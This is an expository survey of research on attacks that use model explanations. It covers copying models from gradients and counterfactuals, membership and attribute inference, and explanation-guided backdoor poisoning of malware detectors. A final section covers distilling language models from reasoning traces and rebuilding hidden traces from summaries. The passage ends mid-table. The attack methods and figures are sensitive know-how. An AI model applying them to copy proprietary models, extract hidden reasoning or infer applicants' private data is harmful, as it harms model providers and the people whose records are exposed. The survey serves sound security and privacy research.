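|---|---|---|
| One layer, digits | 784 | 1 |
| Small convolutional network, digits (95% accuracy) | 1,000 | 10 |
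| Same design, photographs | 10,000 | 100 |

Gradients helped less with bigger models. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two much deeper networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for a copy with 75% accuracy only about tenfold. They hardly helped when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several slightly noisy versions of an image to give people a clearer picture of what mattered, leaked practically as much as the raw gradient.

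Counting queries also overstates the advantage of gradients, because a gradient contains far more numbers than an ordinary reply. A gradient for a digit image contains a number for each of its 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers. A thousand ordinary replies contain 10,000 numbers if each gives a probability for all ten digits. An attacker with gradients needs far fewer queries, which helps where a service charges or monitors by the query, but doesn't necessarily need much less information.

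A competitor who wants to copy a valuable model may have no data like the data it was trained on. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) studies an attacker who trains a second network to generate inputs on which the copy and the original still disagree. Training that network requires the original model's gradient. The attacker would otherwise have to estimate this gradient by sending pairs of slightly different images, but a service that offers gradient explanations supplies it.

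On CIFAR-10, the original model was 95.5% accurate. After 20 million queries, the copy reached 92.3% with explanations and 80.6% without. Oksuz and colleagues cite a later version of the experiment, in which 2.5 million queries with explanations achieved what had taken 20 million without them. Explanations spare the attacker the extra queries needed to estimate the gradient, but that cuts the total by only a seventh, so it accounts for little of the improvement. The exact gradient evidently trains the second network much better than the estimate does.

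The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest. The attack without explanations scored 88.1% when its inventors ran it, but 80.6% when Miura and colleagues did. On photographs of house numbers, both attacks reached 92.5% after 2 million queries. They also tied on CIFAR-10 when both used a different measure of disagreement to train the copy. A service would also be unlikely to overlook 2.5 million queries.

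### Copying from counterfactuals

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) presented the first extraction attack that uses counterfactuals. The targets were neural networks trained on three public data sets: Adult (US census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000), COMPAS (reoffending in Florida) and credit-card defaults in Taiwan. The attacker submitted records, received a prediction and a counterfactual for each, and trained a copy on both.

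After 1,000 queries on Adult, fidelity was about 94% if the attacker had records similar to the training data, about 93% if the attacker knew only how common each value of each attribute was, and 84% to 86% if the attacker had neither and submitted random records. With similar records, fidelity on the Taiwanese data was 98%. Fidelity rose further when the service returned several different counterfactuals for each query, which would also be most useful to an applicant. Knowing the design of the original network made little difference.

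For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on predictions alone. Its fidelity on Adult was only 81% after 8,059 queries. It predicted people's incomes correctly 76% of the time, about as well as giving everyone the same answer, since about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. They note that counterfactuals prevent this kind of failure by pairing every record with one that got the opposite result. An attacker without counterfactuals could probably get part of the same benefit by balancing the two groups before training, so the comparison may overstate the value of counterfactuals.

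Query limits, the obvious defence, look weak against this attack. It doesn't adapt to the replies, so the attacker can send ordinary-looking records in one batch or divide them among several accounts. Some providers also plant watermarks, hidden patterns that let them recognise a stolen copy, but these work only if the thief offers the copy to the public. A bank has some protection that an online prediction service lacks, because each real credit application requires an identity and can lower the applicant's credit score. The bank gives up much of that protection if it lets people try out changes in an online eligibility checker.

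Treating a counterfactual as an ordinary training example ignores the fact that it lies almost on the real boundary. Training tends to place a copy's boundary well away from the examples on either side. If a lender explains only refusals, all the counterfactuals sit just inside the approved region, and the copy's boundary ends up too far into the refused region. *DualCF* (2022) corrects for this by also requesting the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which lies just across the boundary. This doesn't work if the lender never explains approvals.

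The attack in Dissanayake and Dutta's *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) needed explanations only for refusals. They trained the copy to treat counterfactuals as points close to the decision boundary rather than as ordinary approvals. This gave higher fidelity than the method of Aïvodji and colleagues on all four real data sets they tried. They also point out that applicants could harmlessly pool the replies they receive to build such a copy, and use it to check their chances before making an application that would count against them.

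They proved how fast a copy can improve when the service always gives the nearest counterfactual. The shortest step to any smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, as it did with the straight line. Each counterfactual therefore gives the attacker a flat surface that touches the boundary at one point. If the approved region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, all of it lies on one side of every such surface. Together, n surfaces enclose the region in a many-sided shape, or polytope, which serves as the copy. For large n, the expected share of cases on which the copy is wrong shrinks in proportion to

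n^(−2/(d−1)),

where d is again the number of inputs and the test cases are spread evenly over all possible inputs. With two inputs, doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the error to a quarter. With ten, as in the card model, halving the error takes about 23 times as many. A lender with many inputs and a curved boundary can take some comfort from this, though only against an attacker who copies in this way. A region with dents in it is harder to copy, because the attacker has to place the queries much more densely.

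### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree consists of thresholds on single inputs, so it has no curved boundary to approximate. The same is true of a random forest, in which many trees vote. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) showed that an attacker can recover both kinds of model exactly.

Suppose both inputs run from 0 to 1. The attacker asks about the middle, (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second input has changed, so the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on that input. The attacker divides the space there and asks about the middle of each part, requesting the nearest counterfactual within that part. If there isn't one, every case in that part gets the same decision. Once the attacker has dealt with every part, they know that the copy agrees with the original everywhere.

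On the COMPAS data, a forest of five trees with about 490 nodes took 74 queries on average. A forest of 100 trees had 14 times as many nodes but took only 130 queries, because the trees in a large forest mostly repeat one another. These numbers are low, but this version of COMPAS had only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no, which leaves few places for a threshold. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs the model uses. In tests on single trees, the attack usually needed far fewer queries than an older exact method, but its advantage was smaller for large trees on the data sets with the most inputs.

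The attack also needs an unusual service, one that always finds the nearest counterfactual and lets the caller choose the region to search. A lender could remove the guarantee of an exact copy by giving approximate counterfactuals. But Khouna and colleagues found that approximate counterfactuals often helped the older attacks more than exact ones, apparently because they were more varied. With 3,000 queries, those attacks reached 98% to 100% fidelity on the same forests.

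Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez propose preventing extraction by limiting how many different counterfactuals a decider uses. If the model is linear, however, even one counterfactual is enough for extraction when it is the nearest point on the boundary. Their scheme should leak less because it tends to choose a profile well inside the approved region.

### Attributions, and where they fail

LIME and SHAP are widely used methods of feature attribution. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's answers near one case, and SHAP divides the result among the inputs, much as Nair and colleagues did. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), an earlier attack by the three researchers who wrote the survey of explanation attacks, uses both methods to find which inputs matter around a given case, then varies those inputs in the next queries.

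Using LIME and SHAP values to guide queries worked well on simple models of tabular data. A hundred queries were enough to closely copy a logistic regression trained on breast-cancer records. Complex decision trees needed a larger and more varied starting sample. The method failed on images because a single pixel, unlike a line in a loan application, seldom means much on its own, so its LIME or SHAP value carried too little information to guide the queries.

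Other attacks on image models train the copy to reproduce the original's explanations as well as its predictions. Oksuz and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues gained only 1.25 percentage points of accuracy this way on MNIST and 1.53 on a similar set of clothing pictures, but 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on the harder CIFAR-100. Copies trained on predictions alone presumably had little room to improve on the two easier tasks.

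In another experiment, Yan and colleagues tested a defence that makes small, deliberately chosen changes to each explanation before releasing it. The attack's accuracy changed by 0.49 points on house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues take this as evidence that an explanation can look different to a person and still contain the structure an attacker needs. The result could also mean that the attack got most of its information from the predictions, so that altering the explanations made little difference.

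### The same attacker without the explanation

That ambiguity affects much of this literature, because a new attack may succeed through better training or cleverer queries and owe little to the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues write the comparison they recommend, with and without the explanation, as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

Here M measures attacker A's success, for example as fidelity. The symbol o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is the attacker's background knowledge, and Q is the number of queries. They call the difference marginal leakage.

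The joint-training experiment by Yan and colleagues is a relatively clean test of what explanations contribute to an attack. The experiment by Milli and colleagues is nearly as clean, since both of their copies had the same design and learned from the same pool of images. Miura and colleagues matched their two attacks carefully, but the one without explanations performed below its published level. The comparison by Aïvodji and colleagues is much weaker evidence, because the copy made without counterfactuals had learned so little. Khouna and colleagues changed the method of attack along with the kind of reply, so their comparisons with older attacks don't measure what the counterfactuals contributed. This hardly affects their main result, that exact recovery is possible.

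Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) ran the most useful test for lending, reported in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*. They ran two extraction methods, each with and without counterfactuals, against neural networks trained on consumer-credit, card-fraud and housing data. The attacker knew nothing about the training data and submitted random points. With counterfactuals, 50 queries gave 80% fidelity on the credit data and 83% on the fraud data. Without them, the attacker needed more than 1,000 queries to reach the same fidelity. On the housing data, the advantage from counterfactuals shrank to about 4 percentage points by 1,000 queries.

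Some of this benefit probably comes from learning what real customers look like rather than where the boundary lies. A good counterfactual resembles the training data, whereas a random point may describe a customer who could not exist. A competitor with its own customer files would already know what real customers look like, so it would presumably gain less.

Ezzeddine and colleagues then tested noisy counterfactuals, produced by a generator trained with differential privacy so that its output would reveal less about individual training records. On the credit data, with 50 to 200 queries, fidelity fell from 83–87% to 60–75%, close to what the attacker achieved without counterfactuals. On the housing data, the attacker did slightly worse with the noisy counterfactuals than with none, though a sensible attacker would ignore them.

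This protection also makes counterfactuals less useful to applicants. A 2025 follow-up by Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, measured how far a counterfactual raised the model's estimated probability of the desired outcome. On the housing data, the increase was 49 percentage points without noise and 5.5 with the heaviest noise, so an applicant who followed the noisiest advice would usually not have obtained that outcome. Yet the attacker's fidelity after 1,000 queries fell only from about 80% to 72%. Putting the noise into the model itself reduced its accuracy, from 94% to 85% for a model that detects from brain recordings whether someone's eyes are open.

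Differential privacy is a poor defence against model copying. It limits what outputs reveal about any one record, which makes it a natural defence against membership inference. But it doesn't guarantee that the decision rule stays hidden, so an attacker can still copy a model well even if the model satisfies it.

Withdrawing explanations may not restore secrecy, because attackers can generate their own. Yan and colleagues found that these kept part of the advantage that the service's explanations gave. The explanation methods LIME and SHAP typically query the model many times with altered versions of a case, so a service that provides such explanations makes those queries for the attacker free of charge. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how many times a service queries its model for each explanation, as well as how many requests the attacker sends.

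### Evasion and poisoning

Someone who wants to get past a fraud or malware detector may want a copy of it only for practice. A fraudster can test transactions on the copy without the bank seeing the failed attempts. Explanations can also help more directly, by showing which inputs the detector relies on. Such evasion is gaming in the sense of Hardt and colleagues, with the added condition that the disguised program must still run, or the stolen card must still buy something.

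The published experiments mostly concern malware. The 2022 survey *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* describes how Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals to find the features that most influenced a malware classifier. They also used counterfactuals to copy security models, and these copies were more accurate than the ones they made from predictions alone.

Security companies often train malware detectors partly on files that outsiders submit, which gives attackers a chance to influence the detectors. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi and colleagues (2020) used attributions to choose which features of the training files to tamper with. The poisoned detectors then accepted malicious files that carried a particular pattern. The attack worked on several kinds of model and on Windows programs, PDF documents and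 Android apps, and none of the defences they tried stopped it completely.

These results are stronger evidence that knowing which features matter helps attackers than that explaining decisions to the public is dangerous, because an attacker with a similar detector can compute attributions from it without getting any from the target. The 2022 survey found almost no research on explanations that both protect privacy and resist evasion. Oksuz and colleagues have since listed one defence against this kind of poisoning, XRand, which randomises attributions before release, but at the time nobody had validated it against extraction.

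The evidence is thinner still for fraud detectors. With 100 queries, Ezzeddine and colleagues built a copy of a card-fraud model that agreed with the original 90% of the time. They did not test how many fraudulent transactions that passed the copy would also have passed the original. Because fraud is rare, the two models can agree on 90% of all transactions and still disagree on many of the fraudulent ones.

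## Laboratory attacks that recover personal data

Copying a model mainly harms the organisation that built it, but explanations can also expose personal data. If a lender trains its model on past customers' records, an explanation may reveal that a particular person was one of those customers. The explanation also describes the applicant who receives it, so anyone else who obtains it may work out that applicant's income or debts. Oksuz and colleagues treat these as separate problems, because changing how the lender trains its model can protect past customers but does little for the applicant.

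### Whose records trained the model

In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it, which can reveal sensitive information. If a hospital trains a treatment model on patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training data learns that patient's diagnosis.

Models usually fit the records they trained on better than new ones. Training pushes the decision boundary away from those records, so on average they end up further from it than other people's records. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that this difference can be visible in a gradient explanation. Take the lender that scores applicants by 2a − b, and suppose that it converts the score into a probability of approval, p, with the usual S-shaped curve. The gradient of that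 probability is

p(1 − p) · (2, −1).

For an applicant near the boundary, with p = 0.55, this comes to about (0.50, −0.25). For one far inside the approved region, with p = 0.99, it is about (0.02, −0.01), or 25 times smaller. The attacker measures how widely the numbers in the explanation are spread,

Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − μ)²,

where φᵢ is the number for input i and μ is the average over all inputs, and guesses "member" if the result is below some threshold. The total size of the numbers works just as well. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains a few "shadow models" on similar data and sees which value best separates their members from everyone else.

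The attack worked on shoppers' purchase histories, with 600 yes-or-no inputs, and on Texas hospital stays, with 6,170. On the Adult census data and on records of diabetic patients, it did no better than guessing. The model of Texas hospital stays was 98% accurate on its training records and 52% on new ones, so it had memorised a great deal. The Adult model was 85% accurate on both, which left the attacker little difference to detect. But a badly overfitted image model also resisted the attack, because gradients vary so much from one picture to the next. In artificial data with fewer than about 100 inputs, the size of the gradient had almost no relation to whether a record was in the training data, so the attack probably reveals little from a credit model with ten inputs.

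Shokri and colleagues also found that explanations added nothing once the attacker knew the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction for the record was. Their attack therefore matters most where a service returns only a decision and an explanation.

A counterfactual measures the distance to the decision boundary more directly, since the nearest one lies on it. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) began with an attack that classifies a person's record as part of the training data when the counterfactual is far from that record. It needs one counterfactual per person and doesn't need the true outcome. A refined version compares this distance with those from shadow models trained without that person's record.

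Their best result came from data on home-equity credit lines, with 23 inputs. The attack had an AUC of 0.679, meaning it ranked a random member above a random non-member 67.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the attacker set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, the attack correctly identified 5.13% of members. On the Adult data and the diabetes records, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.51 however the service generated its counterfactuals.

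The best result also doesn't fit the theory behind the attack, because Pawelczyk and colleagues had to reverse the rule to get it, guessing "member" when the counterfactual was unusually close. The service in that test used a neural network that imitates the customer data, so that its suggestions look realistic. Such generators tend to produce records close to their training examples, which may outweigh the effect of the boundary. In the same setting, the simple attack, which still took a large distance as the sign of membership, identified 0.16% of members, fewer than guessing would. An attacker therefore has to know how the lender generates counterfactuals before the distance is useful.

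Other data can leak more. Oksuz and colleagues report in *Explanations Leak* (2026) that an attack on a model trained on brain recordings was 58% accurate without counterfactuals and 77% accurate with them.

### Why average accuracy misleads

If an attacker has the records of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses about everyone else, the attack is right 50.25% of the time. That is barely better than chance, even though 100 people have lost their privacy. Researchers therefore increasingly report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only, say, 1% or 0.1% of non-members. Guessing would identify the same 1% or 0.1% of members.

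The result for home-equity credit lines looks more serious by this measure. Among the same 20,000 people, the attack would flag 513 members and 100 non-members, so a flagged person would be a member 84% of the time. But if only one candidate in a hundred were a member, it would flag about 5 members and 99 non-members for every 10,000 candidates. An attacker with a short list of likely customers could therefore tolerate the 1% false-positive rate, but it would be far too high for one searching a whole city.

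An attack that performs poorly on average can still identify some training records with few false positives. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, trained shadow models with and without each candidate record, then checked which group's explanations the target model's explanation resembled more. They tested this on image models pretrained on a large, general set of pictures. On CIFAR-10, the older method, which applies one threshold to every record, had an AUC of 0.56 and caught 0.12% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about the same as guessing. Their best attack raised the AUC only to 0.64 but caught 9.3% of members at the same false-positive rate.

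It also did better than a comparable attack based on the model's loss, which identified 5.4%. This suggests that explanations can sometimes reveal more than the loss does, contrary to what Shokri and colleagues found. However, Huang and colleagues made the comparison on only one data set.

### Stronger attacks on image models

In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, rather than measuring the explanations themselves. Their attacker alters the parts that mattered most or least to the model, step by step, and records how the model's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, the attack's AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931 for seven explanation methods, and it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

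They also ran a version that divided up and altered the images without using any explanation, and it too did much better than older attacks. The marginal leakage, the difference the explanation makes to the same attacker, is therefore smaller than the headline figures suggest. The results also hardly varied between very different kinds of explanation, as one would expect if much of the information came from the repeated alterations. Even so, hiding the other outputs doesn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues tried a defence that distorts the confidence scores but leaves the explanations alone, the AUC was still 0.872 to 0.885.

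In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the explanation. They tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets and concluded that the default settings leaked up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had reported. On CIFAR-10, the share of training images the attack correctly identified, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ranged from about 1% to 45% depending on the method. Anchors, which looks for the smallest set of features sufficient to keep the decision the same, leaked the most. They trace the leaks mainly to attributions concentrated on a few inputs, extreme gradient values, and explanations that change a lot when the image changes slightly.

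These figures are better suited to auditing the worst case than to estimating the usual risk. When the shadow models' members and non-members came from the same source, the attack identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of members. The high rates appeared after Ben Hmida and colleagues took the non-members from a different source, so the attack may have partly learned to recognise where a picture came from rather than whether the model trained on it. The researchers also reported the best of 20 runs, and their shadow models trained on some of the target model's own training images. Without that overlap, the rate for LIME fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, although the rates for three other methods rose.

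*DeepLeak* also tests ways to reduce the leakage. Where an explanation method has adjustable settings, the researchers searched for settings that leaked less. For the other methods, they capped extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added noise. They report 46.5% to 95% less leakage, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

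| Explanation method | Default settings | After these changes | With differentially private training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Anchors | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |

Differentially private training made the CIFAR-10 model about 10% less accurate, whereas changing only the explanations left the model unchanged. But "utility" here means stability, or how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. A method that always returned the same blank picture would be perfectly stable but useless, so the 3.3% doesn't show that a person could still learn as much from the explanation. The researchers also tuned the changes against their own attack and offer no formal guarantee against a different one. Lenders can use the techniques, but they can't assume the percentages would hold for loan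 files, which are unlike the images tested.

### Explanations that contain other people's records

Some explanations show training records directly, so an attacker doesn't need to infer them. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) covers seven explanation methods that use values from the training data. All seven allowed membership inference, and four let an attacker extract training records. One method explains a decision by listing the most similar past cases. Another generates counterfactuals and can be set to choose them only from the training data, which people often do to make the suggestions realistic. With that setting, a refused applicant would receive an actual customer's record as advice.

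Shokri and colleagues also tested explanations that list the training records with the most influence on a decision. An attacker who queried repeatedly could recover almost the whole training set when the data had many inputs. Unusual records have more influence and so appear more often, which puts members of minorities at particular risk.

Publishing a simplified copy of the model can also leak personal data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, describes experiments by Naretto and colleagues in which such copies were more vulnerable to membership inference than the original models, especially when the original had overfitted.

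### Working out the applicant's data

An attribution can reveal the explained person's data even if the model has never seen that person before. The simplest case is a linear model,

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

The shares that Nair and colleagues computed for the card applicant are known as Shapley values. If the model is linear and the reference profile is the average customer, with mean μᵢ for input i, then

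φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), and therefore xᵢ = μᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ.

Suppose the weight on income is 0.002 points per euro, the mean income is €30,000 and an applicant's attribution for income is −16. The applicant then earns 30,000 − 16/0.002 = €22,000.

The attacker can learn the weight and the mean from two applications of their own. If a stated income of €20,000 gets an attribution of −20 and one of €40,000 gets +20, the weight is 40/20,000 = 0.002, and the attribution is zero at €30,000. Rounding protects the applicant a little. If the lender rounds attributions to whole numbers, an attacker who sees −16 knows only that the income is between €21,750 and €22,250. Rounding may not hide whole-number facts at all. In the card example, each inquiry added about 0.34 to the log-odds, so someone who saw only the attribution of 1.010 could tell that the applicant had made three inquiries.

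Toma and Kikuchi, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, proved that an attacker can perfectly reconstruct the input data from exact Shapley values when the model is a linear regression. With other models and approximate values, the results depended on the model and on how the attacker searched for a matching record.

Commercial services often explain nonlinear models and return approximate values. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested whether an attacker could still reconstruct another person's data from the output of explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They used their own models, trained on public data, and assumed the attacker had somehow obtained the person's Shapley values but not the data behind them.

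The first attacker has records similar to the target's, perhaps because it is a competing bank. It sends them to the service, collects the explanations and trains a neural network to reconstruct a record from its explanation. No two people had identical explanations in the experiments, though this is possible in principle. With 100 queries, the average error was about 10% of each input's range. If incomes ran from zero to €200,000, the error would be €20,000, which is accurate enough to place someone in an income bracket but not to find the exact figure.

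The second attacker knows nothing about the customers and submits random records. For each input, the attacker finds the random records whose Shapley values are closest to the target's and averages their input values. If those input values vary too much, the attacker makes no estimate. With 100 queries, the attacker could estimate at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%. With 1,000 queries to Google's service, the attacker estimated 80% to 98% of the inputs to neural networks, but only 49% to 59% of the inputs to random forests, whose jagged boundaries make the inputs harder to infer.

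The more an input matters to the model, the more its Shapley value reveals about it. On the credit-card data, the first attacker's average error was 6% for the input most closely related to the model's output and as high as 28% for weaker ones. On the Adult data, the average error also varied with the type of explanation, from 7.7% with Shapley values to 18.8% with LIME, barely better than the 19.3% from random guessing. But Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values, so this doesn't show that LIME is safe.

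Other attackers want only one fact, such as the applicant's race or sex. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to predict such attributes from explanations. This classifier did better than one that used the model's predictions, and adding the predictions to the explanations didn't help. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack worked even when the sensitive attribute was missing from both the training data and the model's inputs, because other inputs were related to it. A lender that removes sex from its model to avoid discrimination may still send out explanations from which a reader can infer an applicant's sex.

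Several obvious defences failed against Luo and colleagues' attacks. Rounding every Shapley value to one of five, ten or twenty levels weakened the second attack but hardly affected the first, because the combination of many rounded values still identifies a record. Releasing only the values for the most important inputs reduced the number of facts the attacker could recover, but not the accuracy of those recovered. Dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting, mostly helped the attacker by making the model smoother. A list of main reasons with no numbers would withhold the values both attacks rely on, although the applicant would also learn less.

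### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy compares two training sets that differ in one person's record. With parameter ε, it guarantees that the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε from one set to the other. Pawelczyk and colleagues show what this implies for membership inference. If the process that produces counterfactuals is differentially private with respect to the training data, then any attacker's accuracy, averaged over members and non-members, is at most

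1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2.

This gives 55% for ε = 0.1, 82% for ε = 1 and 99.98% for ε = 8, where the guarantee offers almost no protection. In experiments, attacks often do much worse than the guarantee allows. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their image models with ε between 0.5 and 8, and their strongest attack did little or no better than guessing, while the models stayed accurate. But at ε = 8 the guarantee does not rule out a better attack.

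Defenses against these attacks also have different drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that differentially private training could seriously damage the predictions and the explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that it may move the decision boundary, so that people who were refused have to change more to be approved. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) instead generates counterfactuals with differential privacy for logistic regression, and according to Huang and colleagues this reduced what an attacker could infer.

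If a lender computes an explanation only from a differentially private model, the model's privacy guarantee also covers the explanation, because further processing can't reveal more about the training records. If the explanation method also uses raw customer data, for example to calculate a mean income or find a similar past case, the guarantee doesn't cover that use, and the lender has to protect the data separately.

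None of this protects the applicant. Even if the lender learned the weight of 0.002 and the mean of €30,000 with perfect privacy for its past customers, an attribution of −16 would still reveal an income of €22,000. Applying differential privacy to the applicant's own data would make any two applicants' explanations almost indistinguishable. Luo and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because such explanations would not explain the decision in an individual case.

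### Archives of explanations

An organisation that keeps explanation records for accountability stores the data these reconstruction attacks require. Toma and Kikuchi assume that the attacker has someone else's Shapley values. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Zhao and colleagues that reconstructs images from stored predictions and explanations, which the attacker might get from a data breach. Removing names and incomes from such an archive doesn't make it anonymous if the attributions remain.

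Explanation records therefore need the same protection as the applications they came from. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that organisations check the identity of anyone who opens a stored report, limit each person's access to what their work requires, encrypt the reports, log every access and set a deletion date. A caseworker would then see only the explanations for their own cases, and a court would get only the disputed file. An auditor looking for patterns could often start with totals and request individual files only if something looked wrong.

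Luo and colleagues argue for a "right to be forgotten" that covers explanations. When a lender deletes an applicant's data, it would also have to delete the attributions derived from that data, including any copies held by an outside company that analyses them or writes the letters. Deletion makes it harder to investigate complaints that arrive years later, and the law may require the lender to keep some logs.

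Splitting the record would ease this conflict. The model version, the threshold and the name of the manager who approved it contain no applicant data, so an organisation can keep them for as long as anyone might need to establish who was responsible. It can store the applicant's data and explanation separately, with tighter access controls, and delete them once the appeal period ends.

A lender could also store the inputs and recompute the attribution on request, which would leave fewer copies to steal. It would have to keep the exact model and reference profile, and the random seed if the tool estimates Shapley values by sampling, as Google's does. Even then, the recomputed attribution would show what the system should have displayed, which may differ from what the caseworker saw.

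## Experiments on copying language models from their reasoning

The attacks on scoring models use an explanation as a clue to the decision rule. A language model's reasoning trace is more directly useful to someone copying the model, because they can train their own model on it. Distillation means training one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher. Developers use it routinely to make cheaper versions of their own models. But Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported that Chinese companies distilled their models without permission. All three now hide their models' raw traces and show customers a summary at most.

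### What a trace teaches

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, give a school problem as an example. If a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), for which k does ka + b point in the same direction as a − 3b, or the opposite one? OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answers with a short derivation. It works out the two vectors as (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), sets their components in proportion,

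(k − 3)/10 = (2k + 2)/(−4),

and solves for k = −1/3. A reasoning trace for the same problem is much longer. It starts with what "same or opposite direction" requires of two vectors, and after solving the equation it goes back to check whether a negative ratio is allowed. The answer contains only the steps that worked, while the trace also shows how to choose a step and how to check it.

During distillation, training adjusts the student so that each token of the teacher's text (a word or part of one) becomes more probable, given the question x and the tokens before it. The quantity to minimise is

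L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A long trace adds thousands of terms to this sum, and each one corrects the student at a particular point in the work. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that shows its full traces. The traces averaged 6,131 tokens. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it scored 71.2% before training, 61.0% after training on R1's answers alone, and 79.8% after training on both answers and traces. On JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, the corresponding scores were 28.3%, 21.6% and 44.8%. Training on answers alone made the student worse, probably because its makers had already tuned it carefully for such problems and the short answers disrupted its way of working through them.

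Traces may be valuable partly because they include failed attempts. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, for one kind of reasoning task, that a student trained on a capable model's traces can avoid an exponential increase in the work needed to reach an answer. In the proof, this is because the traces include backtracking, where the model abandons a path and returns to an earlier point. But long traces are expensive to train on and make the student verbose, so Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, shortened traces to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length before distillation.

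Developers usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This can only work on problems that the model sometimes gets right. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, 64 attempts produce a success only 0.6% of the time, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward. If distillation raises the success rate to 1%, 64 attempts produce a success 47% of the time. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two methods helped in different ways in practice. Reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy more than distillation did in almost every case, but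 distillation did more for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, when k was large. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy. A trace can therefore be useful to a copier even if the student model imitates it badly.

### Why providers show summaries

The obvious motive for hiding a model's reasoning is to protect a valuable product. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that extracted reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities and reveal information withheld from the final answer. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) write that this information may include rejected hypotheses, tool output, users' data and secrets from the surrounding context. They also found harmful details in the hidden reasoning behind answers that properly refused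 a dangerous request.

OpenAI also raises the safety concern that a copy may acquire the teacher's skill at finding software flaws without the teacher's training to refuse dangerous requests. This gives the company a reason to hide traces even from people who would never compete with it.

A summary of a model's reasoning is meant to give customers the gist while withholding most of the text that could be used to train a copy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 mini reduces about 3,200 tokens of reasoning to 690.

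### Rebuilding a trace from its summary

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's visible output is enough to recreate something like its hidden reasoning trace. They trained an "inversion model" on examples from an open model, whose full traces are available, to write a plausible trace from a question, an answer and a summary. They then applied it to 10,000 outputs from GPT-5 mini, which cost about $70 to collect, and trained student models on the results. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these rebuilt traces against the real ones, but they can be good training data without matching.

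The paper's main result is that rebuilt traces gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 77.6% on MATH500, compared with 56.8% when it trained on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries as they stood. The student's other scores make this look less dramatic. (LiveCodeBench tests programming.)

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
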